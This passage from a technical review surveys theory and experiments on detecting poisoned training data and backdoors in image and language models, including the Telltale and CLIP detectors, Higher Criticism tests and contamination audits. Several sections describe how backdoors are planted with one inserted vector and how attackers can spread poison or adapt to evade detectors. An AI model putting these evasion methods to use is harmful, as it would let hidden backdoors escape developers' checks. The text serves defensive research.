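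Manoj and Blum also give a test for corruption. The defender looks for the classifier with the lowest error on the training set when an adversary can add any permitted trigger to each example. If that error is above 2ε, the defender rejects the dataset. Otherwise, the defender keeps the classifier, which resists the backdoor. The test works because no classifier can both resist the trigger and fit the poisoned labels, so enough poison raises the error.

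Rare poison hardly affects this error. Even if a resistant classifier gets every poisoned example wrong, they add only *s*/*n* to its error. The theorem also requires *n* to be at least of the order of V/ε², where V is the VC dimension, a measure of complexity. Together, these conditions mean that the test can be relied on to reject a dataset only if *s* exceeds roughly 2√(*n*V). A plain average of shifted scores also works when poison is that common. With 250 poisoned documents among 260 million, the defender would accept the data without detecting the poison and still get a resistant classifier.

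A second pair of theorems shows that filtering out the poison and learning a resistant classifier are nearly equivalent. If a defender can delete enough poison without losing many clean examples, training on the remaining data against all permitted triggers gives a resistant classifier. Conversely, a defender who can learn a resistant classifier from poisoned data can split the dataset in half, train a classifier on each half, and delete from each half the examples that the other half's classifier gets wrong. The first theorem holds when up to a third of the data is poisoned, and the second when up to a sixth is. Both assume that the defender knows which triggers are permitted.

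The second theorem in effect gives each example a yes-or-no score for whether the classifier trained on the other half gets it wrong. If that classifier errs on nearly all the poison and on a fraction ε of clean examples, D is about 1/ε. For 250 documents among 260 million, ε would have to be below 1/4,160, or 0.024%. Ignoring constants, the sample-size condition then limits V to about 15, far below the complexity of a language model. The analyst would also have to know ε very accurately to tell 250 extra errors from ordinary ones.

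### A certificate based on trigger size

In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) rely on the observation that effective triggers usually survive random noise. They train a model on the suspect images, then add noise to each image three times. An image's score is the largest change in any label's predicted probability, averaged over the three noisy copies. Predictions usually change more for clean images than for poisoned ones, so a low score is suspicious. They use a small set of clean images to set the threshold below which an image is flagged.

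Their certificate depends on the trigger's size, which is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. It promises to detect any poisoned image whose trigger has a size of at least

σ × (Φ⁻¹(*a* − *t*) − Φ⁻¹(*b*)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to a normal quantile. The model gives the triggered image the attacker's label with probability *a*, and gives the same image that label with noise but no trigger with probability at most *b*. If *a* = 0.99, *b* = 0.01 and *t* = 0.5, the bound is 2.3σ.

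The published proof shows that a small trigger produces a high score, because noise blurs the difference between images with and without the trigger and makes the attacker's label much less likely. It follows that an image with a low score must have a trigger of at least the stated size. The certificate requires the converse, that a large trigger produces a low score, which doesn't follow. A large trigger that works only when every pixel is exact would get a high score. Under the proof's assumptions, any trigger smaller than the bound escapes detection, so the result favours the attacker.

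Attacks with small triggers succeed less often unless the attacker poisons more of the data. When Lin and colleagues poisoned 0.3% of a set of handwritten digits with small triggers, nine kinds of attack succeeded between 14% and 55% of the time. On CIFAR-10, they restored a success rate above 90% by poisoning 10% of the data. RPP then detected 99.7% of the poisoned images when all classes were the same size, but only 46.5% when one class was 200 times larger than the others. An attacker can also add images with noisy triggers and correct labels, which teaches the model to ignore a trigger when noise is present. This reduced detection to 90% with equal classes and 60% with the most unequal ones.

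This trade-off between trigger size and the number of poisoned images links a poison's effect to its visibility, but the link is empirical. RPP also flags too many clean images to detect rare poison. Even if it caught every poisoned image at its intended false alarm rate of 5% per image, D would be only about 19 at that threshold. In the main tests on four image datasets, the actual false alarm rate reached 31%, perhaps because the model had trained on the images under inspection but not on the clean reference images.

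### A single poisoned example

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that one inserted example can be enough to plant a backdoor. The attacker picks a random direction, inserts a long vector in that direction with the desired label, and later adds a multiple of that vector to any input as the trigger. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to every clean example, so the clean data hardly counteract the poison. The attacker needs to know general facts about the training examples, such as their number and maximum length, but doesn't need to see any of them.

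For a linear classifier, the proof requires the poisoned vector to be longer than

½ × (*n*cR + √(*n*²c²R² + 4/C)),

where R is the maximum length of a clean example, c bounds the cosine between the random direction and any clean example, and C is a training setting that controls how closely the classifier fits the data. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 3,072 pixel values, c is about 0.09. The vector would have to be more than 4,000 times as long as R, and almost any score would reveal it.

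That length allows for a worst case in which every clean example counteracts the poison, but much shorter vectors work in practice. On CIFAR-10 and two smaller datasets, Peinemann and colleagues planted working backdoors with vectors no longer than R, so a score based on length could miss them. The trigger that activated the CIFAR-10 backdoor was about four times as long as R, but it is absent from the training data and appears only when someone uses the model.

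If the clean data don't vary in some direction, such as a pixel that is always black, a vector longer than 1/√C is enough for the poison to work, regardless of the dataset's size. The poisoned linear model then treats clean inputs exactly as a clean model would. The vector can be short, but an analyst who looks in that direction will easily spot it, because every clean example has the same value there.

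This suggests measuring displacement in clean standard deviations, as SPECTRE does. Peinemann and colleagues cite an earlier result that, for normally distributed clean data, backdoors work best in the direction where the data vary least. A displacement of a given size covers the most standard deviations in that direction, so the attacker's best choice is also the most visible after whitening. But no theorem here gives the smallest displacement that works, and Peinemann and colleagues explicitly leave detectability open.

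With one poisoned example among *n*, the detection boundary is a shift of √(2 log *n*), which is 4.7 for 50,000 images and 6.2 for 260 million documents.

### Backdoors that a defender can learn

An attacker might try to use cryptography to create a trigger that nobody else can work out, much as only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid digital signature. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this is impossible when the trigger's secret rule affects the training data only through the labels. Training on the poisoned data produces a model that follows the rule, so training is a way to learn the rule from labelled examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples could learn it the same way. Poisoning therefore can't install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn.

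Kaneko tested this on four language models with triggers made of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position, the attacker's model recognised new triggers with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstruction was 85–93% accurate. When the rule combined all 16 numbers with secret weights, both accuracies stayed at about 50%, which is chance level.

The result doesn't cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised against a secret key. It also assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which developers screening a new dataset usually don't have. Kaneko notes that reconstructing a trigger rule is different from detecting that a backdoor exists. The theorem rules out one way of hiding a trigger but doesn't constrain the scores of poisoned examples.

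*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) constructs backdoors that are nearly impossible to detect even from a model's full weights. But whoever trains the model plants them through the randomness of its first layer and leaves the training data unchanged, so the result doesn't settle whether a working poison in the training data has to look different from clean examples.

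### From a backdoor's effect to a shift per example

None of these results gives a lower bound on μ for a score that a developer could compute without knowing the trigger. The influences that Khaddaj and colleagues measure come closest. Suppose that the developer has some triggered inputs, that each training example makes a measurable contribution to the model's output on them, and that the contributions add up. If the *s* poisoned examples together change the output by Δ, their average contribution is Δ/*s*. If clean contributions average zero and have standard deviation *w*, the average shift is

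μ = Δ/(*sw*).

This formula is a direct calculation, not a published theorem. HC relies on the link it expresses, which is that a backdoor with a large effect can't consist entirely of examples with small contributions. For 250 documents among 260 million, HC+ requires a shift of 3.8, so Δ must be at least 950*w*. This condition seems modest, because the total contribution of all the clean documents would vary by about 16,000*w* if their contributions were independent. However, any error in measuring the contributions increases *w*, and nobody could train 100,000 large language models to measure them as precisely as Khaddaj and colleagues did for small images.

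The attacker can reduce μ by using more poison than the backdoor needs. If 1,000 documents produce the same total effect of 950*w*, the average shift falls to 0.95, well below the boundary of 2.4 for that many documents. The developer can respond by measuring contributions on smaller random subsets, as Khaddaj and colleagues did. A random quarter of the data would contain about 250 of the poisoned documents, and each would again have a noticeable effect.

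The need for triggered inputs is harder to avoid. A developer who has them probably already suspects a backdoor, and would use the scores to find the poisoned documents, not to test whether any exist. A developer without them could average each document's contributions to the outputs on all the training documents, a few of which contain the trigger. Even if the errors were independent and averaged out as well as possible, this would divide the shift by √*n*/*s*, or about 64 in the example with 250 documents, reducing a shift of 3.8 to 0.06. To avoid that loss, the developer would have to find the group of documents that influence one another, a search that Khaddaj and colleagues could only approximate.

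## What poison detectors achieve in experiments

Theory gives no minimum shift for a working poison, but experiments show how well existing detectors separate poisoned examples from clean ones. Most of these detectors label every example as poisoned or clean, and researchers report the share of poisoned examples flagged and the share of clean examples flagged by mistake. A global test's false alarm, by contrast, is a mistake about a whole dataset.

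### Labelled images

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, present a detector called Telltale, which examines how each example's loss fluctuates during training. It has four steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and record every example's loss after each pass through the data.
2. Discard the part of each record from before training levels off, and compress the rest with a small neural network.
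3. Apply a Fourier transform, which describes each record by the strength and timing of its fluctuations.
4. Group the results by density and flag the examples that lie outside the main group.

*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) proposes confusion training, which, unlike Telltale, needs some clean data, between 250 and 2,000 images for CIFAR-10. The developer gives the clean images random labels and trains a network on them together with the suspect data, giving the randomly labelled images much more weight. This prevents the network from learning how ordinary pictures relate to their labels, but it still learns to link the trigger to the attacker's label, because none of the clean images contain the trigger. If the network still predicts the label an image has in the suspect data, the image is suspicious. Qi and colleagues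 recommend interfering with training because rare poison often leaves only faint traces in a model trained normally. They tested the method on 14 attacks, using three image datasets and one malware dataset.

Gao and colleagues compared both methods with ASSET, which uses clean data to train a network to have high loss on poisoned examples and low loss on clean ones. The table gives the share of poisoned images found, then the share of clean images flagged, among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

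| Poison in the dataset | Telltale | Confusion training | ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 images with correct labels | 95.5%, 0.6% | 12.0%, 8.3% | 90.7%, 1.5% |
| 1,000 images, backdoor limited to one source class | 97.6%, 0.5% | 96.8%, 2.4% | 73.4%, 37.5% |
| 150 images from an attack built to evade detectors | 95.3%, 2.0% | 93.5%, 4.9% | 65.3%, 24.6% |
| None | 1.2% flagged | 6.6% flagged | 37.0% flagged |

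Telltale did best in every row, though its own developers ran the comparison. Against a simple patch trigger, it found 98.3% of the poisoned images when 0.5% of the images were poisoned and 99.5% when 5% were, with about 0.2% false flags. On text, it found 99.4% of poisoned film reviews at a 3% poisoning rate and 95.4% of poisoned questions at a 1% rate.

The abstract gives Telltale's worst results as detecting 95.52% of poisoned examples and wrongly flagging 0.61% of clean ones, but the paper contains worse results. Some are in the last two rows of the table. Telltale also detected only 94.65% of poisoned recordings of spoken digits, and it flagged 0.75% of clean images in a thousand-class version of ImageNet. The detection rate of about 96% for the hardest trigger is based on only 25 poisoned images. If the detector catches 24 of 25, a 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate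 runs from about 80% to 99.9%.

### Captioned images from the web

Those experiments used far more poison, as a share of the data, than a web-scale attacker would need. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) came closer to the rare-poison setting in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*. They trained CLIP, a kind of model that learns to match pictures with captions, on 2.3 million captioned images from the web. Poisoning 0.01% of them, or about 230, was enough to create a backdoor that worked every time.

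Their best detectors compare each image with a random batch of 2,048 training pairs. They measure how far the image's representation lies from its sixteenth-nearest neighbour, relative to the same distance for the neighbours themselves. At 0.01% poisoning, a batch contains only 0.2 poisoned pairs on average, so a poisoned image usually has no similar poisoned images nearby and looks isolated. The score therefore suits rare poison, unlike spectral signatures, which need many similar examples.

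When CLIP used a ResNet-50 image network, the detector achieved an AUROC of 0.9986 for the patch trigger without clean data. Scoring the whole dataset took 15 minutes on four processors, after roughly 100 processor-hours of training the model. Removing the highest-scoring 1% of pairs and retraining stopped the patch-trigger attack. Across nine attacks with initial success rates of 67% to 100%, removing 10% of pairs reduced the rate to below 1% for seven attacks, and to 10% and 15% for the other two.

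The scores were less reliable when the image network was a vision transformer, with an AUROC of 0.964 for the patch trigger even though ten times as many pairs were poisoned. Huang and colleagues point out that a developer can clean the data with a ResNet and then train any model on what remains.

They also found a backdoor that apparently nobody had planted. The original dataset contains 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. A pattern that the researchers recovered from their own model made it misclassify 92% of test images, and a pattern recovered from a publicly released model did so 99% of the time. HC might well raise an alarm on this dataset, but the developer couldn't tell from the scores whether an attacker was responsible.

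*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also screens captioned images, but without training a model on the suspect data. It ranks examples by six features, such as whether similar pictures have similar captions and how often a phrase recurs, and looks for examples near the top of several rankings. Across 19 attacks, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. But when the researchers varied the amount of poison in one attack, the method missed the poison at all four rates tested below 5%.

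A high detection rate didn't always stop the attack. In one case the method found 91% of the poisoned examples, yet the attack's success rate stayed at about 94%. Removing only the examples the method had found left the success rate at 79% in a separate run, while removing all the poisoned examples reduced it to less than 2%. One would expect this if a backdoor depends on how many poisoned examples remain.

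### Training text for language models

In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) screen fine-tuning text by computing how each example would change the weights in a language model's output layer. They found that clean examples tend to change the weights in a few dominant directions, while poisoned ones spread the change over many. They score each example by this spread and set the cutoff in the gap between two peaks in the distribution of scores, or at a fixed value if there is no gap. The method needs no clean data.

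The detector found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of four question-answering datasets and four attacks, with 10% of each dataset poisoned. Judging by the published F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, it also flagged between 0.02% and 10% of clean examples. It found all the poison at a 1% poisoning rate too, the lowest in the study, but that is about 290 times the poisoned fraction of the smallest model's dataset in Souly and colleagues' experiments. All the attacks taught the model to add the same malicious sentence, which may have made the poison easier to detect than if it had been more varied.

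*ProtegoFed* (2026) reports similar results for federated tuning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. In a hard case, the method found 99.1% of the poisoned examples, but about a third of the examples it flagged were clean.

Other poison was much harder to find. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* tried three text anomaly detectors and a language model used to judge quality. Most configurations detected no poisoned examples, and the best F1 was 0.378. The poisoned examples were fluent, on topic and free of harmful content, so there was little for these methods to detect.

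Sometimes a score separates poisoned from clean examples well but in the wrong direction. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested the common assumption that poisoned text has an unusually high loss. On three tasks the AUROC was 0.029, 0.000 and 0.000, so the poisoned examples almost always had the lower loss. This is probably due in large part to the model having already trained on poisoned data. But the poisoned inputs also had a lower median loss under GPT-2, an older language model that hadn't been trained on them.

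Poisoned examples can have a higher or lower loss than clean ones, depending on the attack. In Gao and colleagues' image experiments, their loss was lower with an ordinary trigger and higher with the trigger that needed only 25 images. One-sided Higher Criticism applied to the loss would therefore miss one kind of attack. A two-sided version would cover both, with somewhat less power.

### From detection rates to a shift

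If clean and poisoned scores are both normal with the same standard deviation, Telltale's headline figures imply that the average poisoned score is μ = 4.2 standard deviations above the average clean score. The cutoff must be 2.5 standard deviations above the clean average, because 0.61% of clean scores exceed it, and 1.7 below the poisoned average, because 95.52% of poisoned scores exceed it. For 50,000 examples, r = μ²/(2 log *n*) is then about 0.8.

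The patch trigger at a 1% poisoning rate gives a larger shift, 6.0. Confusion training gives a shift of 3.8 in the test with one source class but only 0.2 for the 25 images with correct labels. The CLIP detector's AUROC of 0.9986 also gives a shift of 4.2.

HC+ would need a shift of about 2.9 to detect 50 poisoned images among 50,000, and about 3.0 to detect the 230 poisoned pairs among 2.3 million. The better detectors therefore seem to give known attacks shifts well above these thresholds. A shift of 4.2 is still below the 5.0 needed for a mostly correct list of the 50 images. If an attacker could use the images' scores to choose which ones to alter, and each alteration still added 4.2, the poison could also escape the rounding test, which needs 5.3.

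This conversion is rough, for several reasons:

- It uses one point on each distribution. A false flag rate of 0.61% reveals little about the most extreme one in 10,000 clean scores, where HC would find most of its evidence.
- The clean scores probably aren't normal. When Gao and colleagues examined the clean images that Telltale flagged in two tests, about 59% were images that the network also misclassified. These may be a distinct group of odd images, which HC could mistake for poison.
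- Telltale groups examples by density and doesn't apply a cutoff to a single score. Its result for one image depends on the others, so the implied shift may change with the number of poisoned images.
- The uncertainty from having only 25 poisoned images is large. Detection rates of 80% and 99.9% would imply shifts of 3.3 and 5.6.

### Why most flags are wrong when poison is rare

If 50 of 50,000 images are poisoned and Telltale performs at its headline rates, it would flag about 48 poisoned images and 305 clean ones, so only 14% of its flags would be correct. In a corpus of 260 million documents with 250 poisoned, the same rates would give 1.6 million false flags and 239 correct ones.

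The total number of flags is a weak global test for poisoning. With 50,000 images, the 48 correct flags amount to 2.7 standard deviations of the number of false flags, which is not enough for HC+. A continuous score would be much more useful, because turning it into a yes-or-no label discards evidence. If the scores were normal with a shift of 4.2, an average of only 1.6 clean images would score above 4, along with 29 poisoned ones.

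The number of flags is also a poor alarm because the false flag rate isn't stable. It ranged from 0.14% to 1.24% in Telltale's CIFAR-10 tests without evasive attacks, and a change of 0.1 percentage points adds or removes as many flags as 50 poisoned images would. The published rates imply that Telltale flagged about 620 images in the clean dataset and about 584 in one that contained 500 images with the patch trigger, so an alarm based on the total would have rated the clean dataset as more suspicious.

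Li and colleagues' method has the same problem. It removed 5–10% of the data from unpoisoned datasets with a single source, and 20% from one that combined several sources.

Few studies measure how often a detector raises an alarm when nothing is poisoned. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) does so for a related problem, auditing fine-tuned language models to find which task an attacker has poisoned. With a threshold strict enough to clear all 30 clean models in one group, the audit identified the correct task for 27 poisoned models. Looser thresholds raised that number to as many as 72, but flagged more clean models.

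### Attacks designed with the detector in mind

Against the evasive attack in the table above, Telltale still found 95.3% of the poison, but its false flags rose to 2.0%. The implied shift is 3.7, compared with 6.0 for the patch trigger. ASSET found only 65.3% of the poison. The attack was also less effective than the patch trigger, with a success rate of 74% compared with 99%.

The attack's designers were trying to defeat earlier detectors, and it had already evaded spectral signatures, SPECTRE and SCAn, so this was not a full test of Telltale. Li and colleagues ran a harder test, in which the attacker knew everything about their method. Detection stayed at 100% in some cases, but it fell to 1% in one and 12.67% in another. In the 1% case, the attacker's changes also reduced the attack's success rate without any defence from 87% to 8%. In the 12.67% case, the attack's success rate after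 filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%.

Attackers who evade detection therefore sometimes, but not always, lose most of the backdoor's effectiveness. A detection rate measured on existing attacks is best treated as an upper estimate of how well the detector would work against an attacker who has studied it.

### A test of the theory on language models

The closest empirical test of sparse-mixture theory on language models concerns benchmark contamination, where questions used to evaluate a model also appear in its training data. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) assumes that the model saw a fraction α of the questions during training and that an auditor scores *m* questions, for example by the model's loss on each. If ρ² is the chi-square distance between the score distributions of seen and unseen questions, the likelihood ratio has variance (1 +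 α²ρ²)^*m* − 1 on clean data. No test's power can exceed its false alarm rate by more than half the square root of this variance, which also sets the first branch of HC's boundary.

Reliable detection is therefore impossible when αρ√*m* is close to zero. For example, with a 5% false alarm rate and αρ√*m* = 0.3, no test has more than about 20% power. Substituting *s*/*n* for α, *n* for *m* and D for ρ² gives the same limit as in the previous section. Shihab and colleagues take the mathematics from earlier work, including Donoho and Jin's, and present the application to audits as their contribution.

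The paper's own test compares the average score of the audited questions with that of 250 clean ones, instead of using HC, and gets its p-value by shuffling the scores between the two groups. The paper predicts the test's power from the score's efficacy, which is the difference between the average seen and unseen scores divided by the standard deviation of the unseen ones. Efficacy can never exceed ρ and may be far smaller. For normal scores with equal spread, it equals the shift μ, so at a shift of 2 the efficacy is 2 while ρ is 7.3. Averaging the scores would then waste most of the information that HC could get from the highest ones.

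The first experiments covered six combinations of language model and text collection. Efficacy measured on one part of the data was used to predict the audit's power, or how often it would succeed, on another part. The predictions explained 83% to 98% of the variation in power (R²). Their average error was 3 to 11 percentage points overall and 6 to 25 points at intermediate levels of power.

Predicting how many questions an audit needs was less successful. The simple formula for 80% power at a 5% false alarm rate, *m* = (2.486/(α × efficacy))², failed in all nine model and text combinations that passed the relevant checks. The actual power was between 1% and 74%, and the formula typically gave about 59% of the number of questions needed. Efficacy had changed little between the two parts of the data in earlier trials. Shihab and colleagues suspect that the normal approximation breaks down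 for such small audits, some with only 8 to 42 questions, and that the shuffling test is too conservative at that size, but they didn't isolate the cause.

Simulating the actual test with the measured scores worked much better than the formula. In eight of the nine cases, it gave sample sizes with 78.5% to 92% power. In the ninth, the simulation produced no recommended size, while the formula gave a size of 22 questions, which had 1% power.

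Shihab and colleagues also require four validity checks:

- A classifier that reads only the text, without using the model, must not be able to tell seen questions from unseen ones.
- The scores of clean questions must not change much between a clean training run and a contaminated one.
- The distributions of seen and unseen scores must stay the same as the contaminated share changes.
- Paraphrases, near-copies and repeated measurements of one question must count as a single observation.

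All six combinations behind the high R² values failed the first check. Their seen and unseen texts came from different collections, and a classifier could tell the two sets of texts apart with an AUROC of 0.95. The power predictions were still accurate, but the audit may have detected a difference in subject matter rather than memory of the training data.

### What carries over to poisoning

The limit αρ√*m* applies to any independent scores, including those of poisoned examples placed without regard to the data. The practical lessons also apply, so a developer who finds no poison should report how much the test could have detected and estimate that amount by simulating the actual test rather than using a formula. The first validity check has a close counterpart in poison detection, because a harmless change in the mix of documents can look like poison if the reference set came from another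 source.

Measuring efficacy, however, requires examples known to be contaminated. An auditor can create them by training a model on chosen questions. A developer can likewise plant known poison, but the measured efficacy applies only to that kind of poison, and the real attacker may use a different kind.

The experimenters also weren't trying to hide the contamination. In another experiment, Shihab and colleagues added 200 questions to a small model's training data, with four copies of each. Relative to a matched clean run, the exact text shifted the score by 1.0 standard deviations, paraphrases shifted it by 0.7, and text with shuffled words shifted it by 0.4. Exposure to the answers alone had no measurable effect. The versions weren't matched in every respect, but the same information can evidently shift the score less in another form, and an attacker would have a reason to look for that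 form.

The contamination was also much more common than poison is likely to be. In one of the main comparisons, the model had seen 20% of the questions. At that share, any audit of more than 25 questions contains more than √*m* contaminated ones, so a plain average is a reasonable test. In theory, HC should have an advantage when contamination is rarer, but the theory's predictions for that case remain untested on language models.

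### The missing experiment

A direct test would apply HC+, the max test and a spectral test to the same datasets. The first two would use one score per example, and the spectral test would use the representations from which that score is computed. With *n* = 50,000 images, the number poisoned should range from *n*^(1/4) to *n*^(1/2), or 15 to 224, in perhaps five steps. Three attackers would cover the main kinds of contamination. The Huber attacker would vary the trigger independently from image to image, while the oblivious attacker would give all the poisoned images a common design. The adaptive attacker would choose images by their scores, using the developer's scoring model in one version and only a substitute in another.

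The experiment should measure the false alarm rate as carefully as the power. With 500 clean datasets, the experimenter could use half to set each test's critical value and half to measure its false alarm rate, with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. These datasets should come from a much larger collection, because reshuffling the same 50,000 images would hide the natural variation between datasets. With another 100 datasets for each attacker and amount of poison, the experimenter could measure a power of 80% with a standard error of 4 points. The whole experiment, including both versions of the adaptive attacker, would take about 2,500 trained networks.

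Each run should also record whether the backdoor works, because missing an attack that has no effect isn't a failure of the test. Fifteen images may be too few for most triggers to work.

An experiment comparing HC+ with the max test would benefit from including scores that separate poisoned from clean images less sharply, such as those from Huang and colleagues' vision transformer. At a shift of 4.2, both tests would detect 50 poisoned images nearly every time, so the experiment couldn't distinguish them. By direct calculation, the difference in power should be clearest with 224 poisoned images and a shift of about 2.0, where HC+ has 80% power and the max test about 50%.

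Repeating this with thousands of large language models would be too expensive. A cheaper version would train one model on text with a known set of poisoned documents, score every document, and then build many test datasets by drawing different numbers of clean and poisoned scores. Shihab and colleagues used this kind of remixing. They note that it measures a test's power for the scores one model produces, but not how those scores would change if the model had trained on more or less poison.
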